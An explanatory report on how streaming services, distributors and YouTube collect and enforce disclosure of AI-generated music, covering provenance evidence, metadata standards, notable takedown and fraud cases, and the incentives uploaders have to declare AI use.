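# How Streaming, Social and Publishing Platforms Enforce the Disclosure of AI-Generated Content

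## What AI provenance means and why platforms police it

Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and how it was made. For songs, videos, pictures and books, that record now also has to cover whether a generative AI model produced all or part of the work. No public register holds this information. In practice, the companies that carry other people's work to an audience decide what to ask about its origin, which answers to believe and what to do about them. These companies include streaming services such as Spotify, social networks, online bookshops, and distributors such as DistroKid, which deliver musicians' recordings to streaming services for a fee or a share of the income.

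Platforms' rules depend heavily on the distinction between fully AI-generated and AI-assisted work. A work is fully AI-generated if a model made all of it from a prompt, which is a user's typed request. It is AI-assisted if a person made it and used AI for part of the job, such as mixing a recording or drafting a verse. There is no sharp line between the two, and someone who has only the finished file often cannot tell where a work falls.

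### One song, from generator to listener

A song usually passes through more companies than a picture on a social network, so tracing a song's path is a good way to see where information about origin is lost.

Someone types a prompt into Suno, a service that generates finished songs, including vocals, and keeps one of the results. Suno can then know which account made the request, what the prompt was, which model produced the song, and whether the user supplied lyrics or a recording of their own.

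Suno now attaches metadata to each new song download using Content Credentials (C2PA), an open standard for cryptographically signed statements about how a file was made. The metadata identify the song as AI-generated and made with Suno, but omit much of the information Suno has about it. Songs downloaded before the change lack this metadata. Suno also runs a public checker that returns one of three results: Suno's credentials are present, they are absent, or the check is inconclusive. An "absent" result is equally consistent with a human recording, a song from another generator, and a Suno song downloaded before the change.

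The uploader, usually the same person, knows whether the song was changed afterward, for example by re-recording the vocals or replacing the drums. If they exported a new version from an editing program, it may have lost the credentials, which are attached to the file and not to the sound. The uploader therefore knows best how much of the work is AI, but also has the most reason not to disclose it wherever a label reduces their audience or income.

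A distributor receives the audio, a title, an artist name, artwork and answers to the questions on its form. It knows who the customer is and how many tracks that customer sends, but it did not see how the song was made. This is a problem when a distributor wants to accept only some AI-generated music. Earlier in 2026, the distributors Believe and TuneCore said they would not carry music from Suno's models of the time. In September they agreed to take songs from Suno's next model, which Suno is developing with the music industry, according to the company's announcement, *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore* (Shulman, 2026). To apply this policy, the distributors have to tell the output of one Suno model from the output of another, which is not easy from the audio file alone. Suno has said that its audio watermarks and new download limits will apply to songs from the new model.

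Streaming services usually don't deal with the uploader and receive only what the distributor passes on. Spotify's AI Credits, a field in which artists can declare AI use, was first available through a single distributor, DistroKid, according to Industry Folks' *Spotify Adds AI Tags in Song Credits*. Musicians with other distributors could not yet fill it in.

The listener sees a title, a name, a picture and possibly a badge disclosing AI use. A missing badge could mean that no AI was involved, that nobody declared it, or that the declaration got lost before it reached the listener.

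### Four separate questions

Arguments about "AI music" tend to run together four questions that have different answers and call for different evidence.

The simplest question about provenance is whether the maker used AI at all. A singer who writes and performs a song but generates the backing vocals has used AI, though not necessarily in an objectionable way. The singer can disclose this in Spotify's AI Credits, which cover vocals, lyrics and production separately. Spotify reports that artists submit tens of thousands of these credits a day.

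What happens to a track more often depends on how much of it AI made. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reported that Tidal, a smaller streaming service, would reject and remove fully AI-generated tracks from 9 December 2026 but still accept AI-assisted ones. Listeners draw a similar line, though not a sharp one. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) describes a survey of 9,000 people that Ipsos carried out for the streaming service Deezer. In it, 54% found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, and 45% found it acceptable for that artist to use AI to produce, mix or master, but 80% wanted labels on both kinds. Songs that combine human and AI work are harder to classify. On the Reddit forum for Suno users, for example, people can tag a post as a song with human-written lyrics or as one that started from uploaded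 audio. A song with human-written lyrics and generated music is not fully AI-generated in the strict sense, but a listener or a detector may well classify it that way based on the sound.

Platforms also police imitation. Under the Spotify policy reproduced in TipRanks' *Spotify announces new AI policies to crackdown on deepfakes, misleading content*, a track that uses an AI copy of a living singer's voice is legitimate if the singer authorised it and a violation if not. Authorised and unauthorised versions could be identical, so analysing the audio cannot show whether the singer consented. YouTube has built its new tool around this limit. As Diab (2026) explained in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, the tool scans for AI simulations of a participating artist's singing voice, then lets the artist choose between requesting removal and letting the video stand.

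The last question is whether the uploader is deceiving anyone. The deception may concern only who the artist is, or it may be fraud. The Velvet Sundown, a band that did not exist, drew a large audience in 2025 while its creators circulated AI-generated photographs of the supposed members (Carman, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, 2026). Michael Smith of North Carolina released hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and had bots stream them billions of times. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million (Music Business Worldwide, *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*). In October he was sentenced to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). The scheme was fraud because of the bots, and it would have been just as criminal if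 Smith had written the songs by hand. AI gave him a catalogue large enough to spread the fake plays thinly across it.

Spotify's AI Persona badge, introduced in September 2026, goes on profiles whose public identity looks like a photorealistic AI creation, regardless of how the music was made. Mixdown's *Spotify rolls out an AI Persona badge for AI-generated artists* pointed out that a musician who uses AI tools in the studio but releases under their own name does not get the badge. By the same logic, a human band that used AI-generated faces as its public identity could get one.

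For evidence, a platform has four places to look:

- A declaration is the uploader's own statement about AI use.
- Signed metadata, such as Content Credentials, are a statement that the generating or editing software attaches to the file, with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering.
- A watermark is a hidden signal that the generator puts into the content itself, as Google DeepMind does with SynthID in the output of its music model Lyria.
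- A detector is a classifier that judges from the content alone whether AI made it, without any mark or declaration.

All of these mainly help show whether AI was involved and, to a lesser degree, how much. They are weak evidence of consent and nearly useless for detecting fraud, which requires data on plays. Deezer, for instance, withholds royalties for manipulated streams whether or not AI made the song.

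### Why the job fell to platforms

Generators are poorly placed to do this work, even though they start with the fullest record, because they can't track a song once it has been downloaded. Suno can check a file that somebody brings to it, but it can't see what a distributor delivers. It has also declined the role. *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, written by its chief executive in August 2026, sets out as company policy that artists and platforms should decide what they want to disclose and that Suno's part is to build the tools (Shulman, 2026). This position makes commercial sense, since many of Suno's customers would presumably rather choose for themselves.

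Suno is a company that regulators can locate, but some music models are open, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computer. Users can then disable or delete the code that adds a watermark. A law can require the developer to include that code, but it does little to stop users from removing it from their own copies.

The best-known evidence on whether listeners can recognise AI-generated music comes from Deezer. In October 2025, Ipsos played three tracks online to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked them whether each was fully AI-generated. Two of the tracks were, and Deezer (2025) reported that 97% of participants failed the test. The samples were all rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

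The 97% figure is easy to misread. If "failed" means getting at least one of the three tracks wrong, someone guessing at random would fail 87.5% of the time. Guessing alone would therefore produce most of the 97%, and many of those who failed may have had two tracks right. Still, people did worse than chance, so something about these particular songs seems to have misled them. Three tracks are too few to show whether the same would happen with other songs. Deezer also has a stake in the result, since it now licenses its own detector to the rest of the industry.

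A more careful experiment found a milder result. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with recordings by independent musicians from a collection that predates Suno. The analysis covered 1,232 answers from 308 listeners, after excluding inattentive participants and anyone who already knew one of the songs. When the pairs were random, listeners who named one song as AI were right 53% of the time, statistically no better than chance. When the two songs were matched for genre and similarity of sound, the figure rose to 66%, apparently because a close comparison makes the oddities easier to hear. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did people who already knew about AI music services. But these percentages exclude the 43% of answers in which listeners said that both songs were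 AI, that neither was, or that they could not tell. If those answers count as misses, listeners identified the AI song only about a third of the time. The Suno songs date from February 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well be harder to identify.

People can also be confidently wrong, which would explain a result below chance. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), listeners who heard calm music without labels got the origins right only 13.7% of the time. 80.4% took the human piece for AI, and 76.5% took the AI piece for human. With upbeat music, 56.9% were correct. Together, the studies support a more modest claim than the 97% headline: an ordinary listener who hears one unlabelled song in a playlist, with nothing to compare it to, cannot be relied on to notice that it is AI-generated.

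In Deezer's 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists held no fully AI-generated music. Among some 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services that October, Deezer's detector flagged at least one such track in the libraries of 57%. These are different groups, so the figures don't show how many individuals were mistaken, but the gap is wide enough that many must have been.

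Finally, platforms can police AI provenance because they control recommendations and royalty payments, and they have a financial reason of their own to do so. Many streaming services split a pool of subscription money largely according to plays, so a bot that repeatedly plays a generated song takes income from the other musicians in the pool. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that fully AI-generated tracks draw only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, but that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. A service that ignored where its uploads came from would pay royalties on a lot of fake listening, whatever its subscribers or the record labels thought about AI.

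### Private rules first, laws later

Platforms enforce provenance mostly without a law that requires them to. Their rules began as terms of service, which anyone who uploads has to accept. Deezer started running its detector at the beginning of 2025 and began labelling albums that June. Spotify published its policy on voice clones in September 2025. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, but the Act's transparency duties did not apply until 2 August 2026. PPC Land's *Spotify drops AI Persona artists from recommendations in mid-September* (2026) notes that Spotify announced its badge nine days after that date. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (2026), a study by outside experts of how to meet one of the Act's transparency duties, came out in May 2026, eleven months after Deezer began labelling.

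Platforms can write and change their own rules quickly. Tidal went from labelling AI tracks and withholding their royalties to banning them, with about two weeks' notice. The company that writes a rule usually also decides disputes about it. For example, an artist who objects to an AI Persona badge on Spotify appeals to Spotify, the company that applied it.

Each company writes its own rules, so the Suno song, fully AI-generated and released under the uploader's real name with no declaration, is treated differently on each platform. From 9 December, Tidal will reject it if it detects the song. Deezer will keep it, label it and leave it out of recommendations. Under YouTube's new policy, as summarised in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026), it can still earn advertising money but will get no share of subscription revenue. On Spotify it may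 carry no label.

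## Music cases: who noticed, who acted and how fast

Most of these disclosure rules did not exist when the best-known AI songs came out, so anyone who wanted such a song taken down usually had to find other grounds. Those grounds, and how long it took, varied a lot from song to song.

### Michael Smith, 2017–2026

Michael Smith was using bots to play songs before he had any AI-generated ones. *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the US Department of Justice's indictment, quotes an estimate of his earnings that he emailed to himself in October 2017. He calculated that his 1,040 bot accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays. At half a cent per play, they would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

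Smith needed more songs because streaming services look for sudden surges on a single track, and his own catalogue was small. He tried using a music publicist's catalogue, then selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough material. "I can't run the bots without content," he wrote in 2019. By then he had a contract with an AI music company for 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month, for the greater of $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue. If he had spread the plays in his 2017 estimate over 10,000 songs, each would have had about 66 a day, which would be unlikely to draw attention. The files arrived with strings of letters and digits for names, and Smith gave them randomly generated titles and artist names, such as "Calm Baseball" and "Camel Edible".

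Companies noticed Smith's pattern of plays early. In March 2018, months before he began streaming AI songs, a distributor told him that one of his tracks fitted the usual pattern of streaming abuse. That October, the same distributor said that several stores had reported him and that it planned to remove his releases. In March 2019, a streaming platform told another distributor that it believed Smith had committed fraud. Smith denied the accusations each time and demanded that the platform reinstate his music. The scheme continued, and by June 2019 he counted 88 million total plays and earnings of about $110,000 a month.

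The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit that passes streaming royalties to songwriters in the United States, stopped paying him in March or April 2023, five years after the first warning. His representatives assured the collective that he was the human author of every song. They may have had a legal reason to say this. The lawyer Mark Goracke (2023) explained in *The Summer of "Deep Drakes"* that US copyright protects only what a human has created. Admitting that AI wrote the songs could therefore have undermined his claim to songwriter royalties even without the bots.

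Prosecutors charged Smith in 2024. He pleaded guilty to a count that carries at most five years, Music Business Worldwide reported, and the prosecution asked for nearly four. His lawyers argued that he should avoid prison because the scheme had hardly affected other musicians and the publicity was deterrent enough, according to *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026). The prosecution and several industry groups disputed both points. One group, the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, told the court that people attempt this kind of fraud because they see little legal risk. The 18-month sentence came eight and a half years after the first distributor's warning.

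### "Heart on My Sleeve", April 2023

"Heart on My Sleeve" was a new song with AI copies of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, who both record for Universal Music Group. An anonymous user called Ghostwriter977 posted it on TikTok on Saturday 15 April 2023, according to Paul's *A viral Drake and The Weeknd collaboration is completely AI generated*. It also reached the streaming services through a distributor. By Monday it had over 15 million views on TikTok, 625,000 plays on Spotify and 250,000 on YouTube, according to Music Business Worldwide's *AI ‘fake Drake’ track deleted on Spotify, YouTube, TikTok*. The AI voices were the song's attraction, so nobody needed to expose them.

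Apple Music, Deezer and Tidal removed the song on Monday. By the end of that evening, Ghostwriter's uploads were also gone from Spotify, YouTube, SoundCloud and TikTok. This was two days after the TikTok post, but the streaming services may have had the song for longer. Our Generation Music dates the streaming release to 4 April, whereas The Verge's *AI Drake just set an impossible legal trap for Google* (2023) places it after the song's success on TikTok.

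Universal's public statement objected to the training of AI on its artists' recordings and to infringing AI content on streaming services. Universal did not own the song, an original composition, and an imitation of a voice is not a copy of any particular recording. But the track opened with the producer Metro Boomin's "tag", a short audio signature that he puts on his work. According to The Verge, Universal based its formal notice to YouTube solely on the tag, which it treated as an unauthorised sample. It was unclear whether the tag was sampled or AI-generated. YouTube said that it had acted on a valid notice about a sample, and that the use of AI made no difference to its legal duties.

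This was a weak basis for a takedown. If Ghostwriter had uploaded the song again without the tag, Universal would have had no obvious copyright claim. Universal also couldn't really use Content ID, YouTube's automatic matching system, because it looks for works the claimant owns, so the company had to report copies one URL at a time. The Los Angeles Times' *Fake AI-generated Drake/the Weeknd song pulled from streaming services* (2023) noted that the song was still on YouTube and TikTok on Tuesday morning, and the fan uploads remaining on TikTok had more than 4 million views in total.

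The streaming services did not explain why they removed the song. One person familiar with the events told The Verge that Universal had not sent them takedown notices. Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music, Deezer, TIDAL pull down viral AI ‘fake Drake’* reports that the song's details on Spotify named neither star, so a false artist credit isn't an obvious explanation there either. Streaming services can drop a track for any reason, and they depend on Universal for a large part of their catalogue, so an informal complaint may well have been enough.

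### Two invented bands, summer 2025

The Devil Inside released "Bones in the River" on 16 May 2025. The Next Web (2025) reported that the song had 1.6 million plays on Spotify by the end of June and that its credits there named no creator. Deezer flagged the same song as AI-generated and credited it to a Hungarian drummer. Spotify had no comparable detection tool at the time. John Oliver's television show also featured the band in an episode about low-quality AI content.

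The Velvet Sundown drew far more attention. It released albums on 5 and 20 June, and its songs appeared in playlists that Spotify generated, according to The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown’s AI saga is 2025’s weirdest music story* (2025). A Reddit user called the band entirely AI-generated on 25 June, when it had some 300,000 monthly listeners, according to a blog post by the headset maker VIVE. The press picked up the story, and the audience grew. The band later had over 1.4 million monthly listeners, according to *The Velvet Sundown* from Berklee, the American music college. Bots may account for some of these, but the publicity evidently attracted listeners, at least for a while. Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, told the American broadcaster NPR that acts like this gain listeners when the media cover them and lose them soon afterwards.

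Finding out who was behind the band took longer. A man calling himself Andrew Frelon ran an X account in its name and at first insisted that the musicians played real instruments. On 2 July he told *Rolling Stone* that the band had used Suno. The next day he admitted that he had nothing to do with the band and had wanted to show how poorly journalists check their sources. The band itself confirmed on 5 July that its music was made with AI, a month after its first album. By then reporters had published Frelon's confession, and a platform that relies on what an account says about itself could be misled in the same way.

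By 7 July, 17 days after the second album's release, Deezer had put a notice on it saying that AI might have created some of its tracks. Spotify left the band's page as it was, and a third album appeared there on 14 July. GBH's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025), which carries NPR's report, explains that the page broke no rule because it was not pretending to be an existing artist. Spotify said that it did not police the tools artists use, but did act against deception, impersonation and spam. It apparently defined deception more narrowly than the ordinary sense of the word, which would seem to cover a biography of four musicians who did not exist.

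It changed its position 14 months after the band's debut, when it announced the AI Persona badge. Carman used The Velvet Sundown as an example of the problem the badge addresses.

### Songs on other people's pages, 2025–2026

On 14 July 2025 a new song called "Together" appeared on the official Spotify page of Blaze Foley, a Texas country singer who died in 1989. Dexerto's *Spotify is reportedly publishing AI tracks from dead musicians* gives the date. The cover was an AI-generated picture of a man who looked nothing like Foley. In 404 Media's *Spotify Publishes AI-Generated Songs From Dead Artists Without Permission*, Craig McDonald, who owns the label that distributes Foley's music and manages the page, said any fan would know at once that the song wasn't Foley's.

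Spotify removed the AI-generated song from the late country singer's profile after fans and the label had flagged it and 404 Media had reported on it, according to TechRadar's *Spotify had to pull an AI-generated song*. The press coverage doesn't show which of these prompted the removal. The song was gone by 22 July, when The Fader published *Spotify responds after AI-generated song appears on late country singer’s profile* (2025), so it was up for eight days at most. Spotify said the song violated its policy on deceptive content. It also said that SoundOn, TikTok's distribution service, had delivered the song, as quoted in Slashdot's *Spotify Publishes AI-Generated Songs From Dead Artists Without Permission*. A fake song also appeared on the page of another dead songwriter, Guy Clark. The reports give no audience figures for either track.

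Foley had a label owner who knew his work and was willing to talk to reporters. A fake song might have stayed up much longer on the page of an artist nobody was watching. Fourteen months later, *Scammers have been inserting fake songs onto real artist's pages* (Bonk, 2026) described a distribution loophole that still let scammers place songs on real bands' profiles and collect the royalties. *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Spotify plans to offer its Artist Profile Protection tool to all artists by the end of 2026.

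### "I Run", autumn 2025

After teasers in October 2025, "I Run", by the British dance act HAVEN., reached number 11 on Spotify's US chart and number 25 worldwide, according to press coverage in Slashdot's *Viral Song Created with Suno's genAI Removed From Streaming Platforms*. It eventually drew about 1.95 billion views on TikTok across more than 503,000 videos, according to Mixmag's *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'*.

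Many listeners thought the voice was that of the British singer Jorja Smith. HAVEN. briefly encouraged the comparison by adding a hashtag of her name to a post, which it later deleted, according to Beck in *The music industry is getting used to AI*. Smith then told her followers that the voice was not hers. It belonged to the producer, Harrison Walker, who had used AI to make it sound female. The song was therefore AI-assisted, and a rule against fully AI-generated music would not have covered it. Smith's label, FAMM, claims that the AI was trained on her recordings and has demanded a share of the royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith’s label FAMM seeks share of royalties from viral track*.

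The major streaming services removed "I Run" on 14 November, between two and six weeks after the first teasers. They had received notices from The Orchard, which releases Smith's music, and from two record-industry bodies, the American RIAA and the international IFPI. The notices alleged misrepresentation of another artist and copyright infringement, but Spotify cited only its impersonation policy.

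The compilers of the UK singles chart then suspended the song because of the takedown notices, according to the statement printed by The Music. Billboard also withheld it from its US charts.

Ten days after the removal, HAVEN. released the song again with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon. The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025) found that version available on streaming services and TikTok. Since only the voice had changed, the platforms had evidently objected to the original vocal. The re-release also makes it hard to believe that the copyright allegation had much to do with the melody or lyrics.

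### What set off the action

The cases sort roughly as follows. Smith appears twice because the companies and the prosecutors acted years apart.

| Trigger | Case | Action | Stated ground | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-holder's notice | "Heart on My Sleeve" | Removal by YouTube; reasons of the streaming services unknown | Copyright in a sample | 2 days from the TikTok post |
| Rights-holder's notice | "I Run" | Removal by streaming services | Impersonation | 2–6 weeks from the first teasers |
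| Complaints and a press report | Blaze Foley's page | Removal by Spotify | Deceptive content | 8 days at most |
| Platform's own detection | The Velvet Sundown | Label on Deezer | Possible use of AI | 17 days at most, for the second album |
| Platform's own detection | The Devil Inside | Label on Deezer | AI-generated | About 6 weeks at most |
| Fraud checks by stores and distributors | Michael Smith | Warnings and planned removal | Streaming abuse | From March 2018 |
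| Prosecutor | Michael Smith | Criminal charges | Wire fraud and money laundering | 6 years from the first warning |

No chart compiler prompted a removal. For "I Run", the compilers waited for the takedown notices and then relied on them.

Platforms removed a song fastest when it harmed an identifiable person who had a company to complain for them. Universal got a song removed within a weekend. Smith's fraud ran for years, taking too little from each of a very large number of musicians for any of them to notice the loss in a royalty statement. Audience size probably matters too, but its effect is hard to separate from the complainant's influence, because the two songs with the biggest audiences also drew complaints from the biggest companies.

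Even the quick removals came after the songs had received most of their attention. "Heart on My Sleeve" had 15 million TikTok views before TikTok took down the original, and "I Run" was already a hit when it was removed.

People rarely seem to have caught these tracks by sound alone. More often, they noticed that a dead artist had released a new single, or that an unknown band had hundreds of thousands of listeners and obviously artificial photographs. This fits the finding that people are poor at recognising AI music when they have nothing to compare it with. Foley's case comes closest to an exception, because his label and fans knew his style. But they recognised only that the singer wasn't Foley, which would also have been true of a human impostor.

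### Whether missing disclosure was ever the reason

No company cited a failure to disclose AI use when it removed these tracks. The companies that gave a reason cited copyright, impersonation, deception about the artist or manipulated plays. An honest AI label would not have prevented any of these removals. "Heart on My Sleeve" was already widely known to use AI, "Together" still would not have belonged on Foley's page, and Smith's use of bots would still have been fraudulent.

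The main complaint about The Velvet Sundown was the missing disclosure, and the music stayed up. Deezer's labels are an exception to the pattern. Deezer added them because the music was AI-generated, without needing a complaint, but it left the songs available.

This pattern is weaker evidence of platforms' priorities than it might seem. Spotify had no system for labelling AI music when it was dealing with The Velvet Sundown, so the band had broken no disclosure rule that Spotify could enforce. Tidal's coming ban will make full AI generation itself a ground for removal, so an uploader who declares it honestly will still lose the track.

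Cases that reach the press are also a poor sample. Journalists write about famous voices, dead singers and songs that do suspiciously well, so any list compiled from news stories is bound to make rights-holders and reporters look important and platforms' automatic checks look unimportant. A track that Spotify deletes before anyone plays it makes no news. According to McNeal, Spotify says it has removed over 75 million spam tracks and taken over 50 million "AI slop and spam" tracks out of its recommendations. Those totals mix AI music with other spam, so they don't show how much of it was AI. But they are large enough that most enforcement, counted by tracks, must happen without a complaint from a star or a story in the press. Spotify acted against those tracks because they were spam, again not because they failed to disclose AI use.

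The sample also includes no case in which a platform mistook a human recording for AI, so it provides no evidence of how often that happens or how long the musicians wait for a correction.

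## Asking uploaders to declare AI use

Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube now ask uploaders whether they used AI, each in a different way. Declarations are easy to collect and can cover uses of AI that leave no trace in the sound, such as lyrics that a chatbot wrote and a person sang. Whether uploaders answer truthfully depends largely on what they would lose by disclosing AI use.

### From the upload form to the streaming service

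According to its *XML reference*, the music distributor LabelGrid asks uploaders to declare AI use separately for the sound recording and the composition, meaning the song itself. The track form has a menu for each, with the same four choices: no generative AI, minor AI assistance, material portions generated by AI, or entirely generated. The cover art has its own setting. A musician who wrote a song and played all the instruments but generated the lead vocal with AI would choose "material portions" for the recording and "no generative AI" for the composition.

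LabelGrid turns these answers into a standard message called an Electronic Release Notification (ERN), which record companies and distributors use to send the details of a release to streaming services. The format comes from DDEX, the music industry's standards body for exchanging data. In April 2025, DDEX told the World Intellectual Property Organization that it had updated its standards so that a sender could mark music as totally, partially or not at all AI-generated. Version 4.3.2 of ERN has three fields for this:

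- ContainsAI applies to a track, a cover image or a whole release, and takes the value None, Partly or All.
- AiContribution takes the same values but applies to one credited role, such as vocalist, guitarist or lyricist.
- SpecialContributor replaces a person's name where AI did the whole of a role. Its only value is GenerativeAI.

The musician's track would therefore have ContainsAI set to Partly. Her credits as guitarist and songwriter would have AiContribution set to None, and the vocalist would be listed as GenerativeAI, with no name. A streaming service could see that AI supplied the voice, but not which model was used.

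The conversion loses some information. "Minor assistance" and "material portions" both become Partly, so the track-level field doesn't distinguish a little AI help from a generated lead vocal. LabelGrid also gives each track the higher of its two answers, and each release the highest value among its tracks and artwork. If AI wrote a song and a human band performed it, LabelGrid delivers the track as All. An album of entirely human recordings can get All at the release level if its cover is AI-generated.

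The band's case also fits poorly with the standard's consistency rule. According to Sound Credit (2026), a company that sells software for music credits, a recording marked All may list only generative AI contributors, so the band could not be listed. DDEX itself says the signal works "at, for now, a very simple level".

Distributors collect these answers in different ways. Offstep's *Understanding AI Usage Levels in Music Creation* tells musicians to declare a level of AI involvement for each track and warns that automated checks may test the answer. For now, tracks at every level remain eligible for payment from Offstep. Another distributor, recordJet, tells artists that Apple makes distributors responsible for labelling and that recordJet will handle it. However, recordJet still has to ask artists about their AI use or guess, because it did not make the music.

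### What the services do with the answer

Spotify began showing AI Credits in April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits*. Spotify tells distributors that it accepts a credit only for a role that AI generated entirely, and it recommends against free-text fields. On its help page, Spotify says artists should credit a person and an AI separately if they shared a role. Listeners can see the credits only in the mobile app, in the song credits and the Now Playing view, and Spotify does not label the track as a whole. Disclosure is optional, and artists don't have to update older releases.

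Spotify counts tens of thousands of AI credits a day, but one song can produce several. Deezer was receiving over 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*. If Spotify receives about as many, and each needs three or four credits, full disclosure would produce around 200,000 credits a day from those tracks alone. This rough estimate suggests that most fully AI-generated songs reach Spotify undeclared, either because the uploader did not declare the AI use or because the distributor could not pass the declaration on.

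Apple introduced AI Transparency Tags on 4 March 2026. A label or distributor adds a tag if AI generated a "material portion" of the artwork, the recording (the Track tag), the composition or the music video. Apple left them to decide what counts as material. Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency* advises clients that using an AI tool somewhere in the process does not by itself require a tag.

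The tags were optional at first, and Apple's documentation stated that if a tag was missing, "none is assumed". PPC Land's *Apple Music's new AI tags put the honesty burden on labels* (2026) concluded that the system relied entirely on self-declaration. That was a fair reading in March, but in April Apple Music vice president Oliver Schusser revealed that the company had developed technology to see what labels and distributors were delivering, including which AI model had made it. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music* reported that Apple uses this technology to check the declarations. By May, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to 'keep music fair'*, the largest distributors had started sending tags, but listeners could not see them.

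On 20 August Apple told its partners that the tags would become mandatory and that tagged content would carry a visible "Made With AI" label later in the year. The requirement includes anything "primarily derived from a generative AI service". Two days later the tags were still optional in Apple's public specification (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*). In the October version of the specification, Apple (2026) added a Persona tag, similar to Spotify's AI Persona badge.

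Apple justified the duty to declare AI use by telling labels and distributors that they were "best positioned to know" how their content was made. The claim is reasonable for a record label that booked the studio and paid the singer, but much less convincing for a distributor like recordJet. Schusser acknowledged that many companies may not know how much AI is in their catalogues.

### The same song under different schemes

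The record industry has proposed a third system. FIMI's *Music community introduces new labeling program to distinguish Generative AI* sets out two voluntary labels that a group of trade bodies, including the IFPI and the RIAA, announced in July 2026. A recording is "AI-Generated" if AI made all or the primary portion of its creative elements, such as the lead vocal or a key instrumental part. It is "AI-Assisted" if humans performed the lead vocal and primary instruments but used generative AI for some expressive elements. The labels don't cover lyrics, composition, videos or cover art.

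Applying the published definitions to a few typical songs gives quite different results.

| Song | ContainsAI on the track, under LabelGrid's rules | Spotify AI Credits | Apple tag | Record-industry label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI made everything from a prompt | All | Every role | Track and Composition | AI-Generated |
| AI lead vocal, the rest human | Partly | Vocalist | Track | AI-Generated |
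| AI wrote the words and music, humans perform | All | Lyricist and composer | Composition | None |
| AI backing vocal, the rest human | Partly | Backing vocalist | Track, if the part is "material" | AI-Assisted |
| Human song with an AI cover | None | None | Artwork | None |

A musician who uses AI for the lead vocal gets the same industry label as someone who typed a prompt and kept the result. Spotify designed its credits to avoid this, and called AI use "a spectrum, not a binary" in a statement that Sound Credit quotes. The industry bodies wanted a label that fans would understand at a glance, and a list of roles in the song credits takes longer to understand.

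These differences also make false declarations harder to prove. An uploader who describes a song honestly to every service can still end up with an AI label on one and none on another, so a mismatch between services is not evidence of lying.

### Realism as the test on YouTube

YouTube requires creators to declare content that AI has generated or meaningfully altered if it looks realistic. The main test is whether viewers could mistake the video for reality. The requirement formally took effect on 21 May 2025, according to PPC Land's *YouTube shifts generative AI labels to spots viewers will actually see*.

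In May 2026, YouTube moved its AI label to a more prominent place, directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts, its short vertical videos. But the disclosure stays in the expanded description for animated, unrealistic or slightly altered content. YouTube also began using internal signals to identify AI content that creators had not declared, though creators must still declare it.

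Creators can correct some of these labels by updating their answers. They cannot change a label if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools, if the file contains C2PA metadata, or if YouTube applied the label after a manual review, according to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*. If creators consistently fail to disclose AI use, YouTube may remove their content or suspend them from the YouTube Partner Programme, through which they earn money.

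### When honesty pays

Three quantities determine whether an uploader has a selfish reason to declare AI use. Let L be the uploader's loss of plays, income or reputation from a label, and let q be the probability that the platform detects undeclared AI. If the platform detects it, the uploader receives the label anyway, plus an extra penalty, P.

Declaring costs L for certain. Silence costs nothing if the platform misses the AI and L + P if it doesn't, so the expected cost is q(L + P). Declaring pays only if

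L ≤ q(L + P), which rearranges to P ≥ L(1 − q)/q.

If the platform catches half of all silent uploaders (q = 0.5), the penalty has to be at least as large as the loss from the label. If it catches 90%, one ninth of that loss is enough. For a musician who would lose $90 from a label, the minimum penalty is $90 at a detection rate of 50%, $10 at 90%, and $810 at 10%.

Without an extra penalty for failing to declare AI use, uploaders do better by staying silent unless detection is certain. Spotify's rule for AI Persona profiles has almost no such penalty. By default, Spotify leaves these profiles out of its recommendations whether the artist declared the persona or Spotify's reviewers identified it. The main difference is that listeners can tap the badge to see which happened. An artist whom the reviewers catch can still self-disclose afterwards, and will have kept the recommendations until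 then. Spotify is starting with profiles above a certain audience size, so a small artist's chance of being detected is close to zero at first.

An artist who cares only about reach should therefore say nothing and wait. Some will declare anyway, because they value honesty or because being an AI character is part of their appeal, in which case L may be zero or negative. But the rule gives the artists who benefit most from passing as human little reason to declare their AI use.

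AI Credits are different because L, the loss an artist expects from disclosing, is small. Spotify has said that it won't down-rank tracks for disclosing how they were made, and many listeners probably never open the part of the app where the credits appear. Even a low chance of detection can then be enough to get artists to disclose, and some may do so out of goodwill with no chance of detection at all. This may explain why artists submit so many credits, but it doesn't show that they would be equally open if disclosing lost them listeners.

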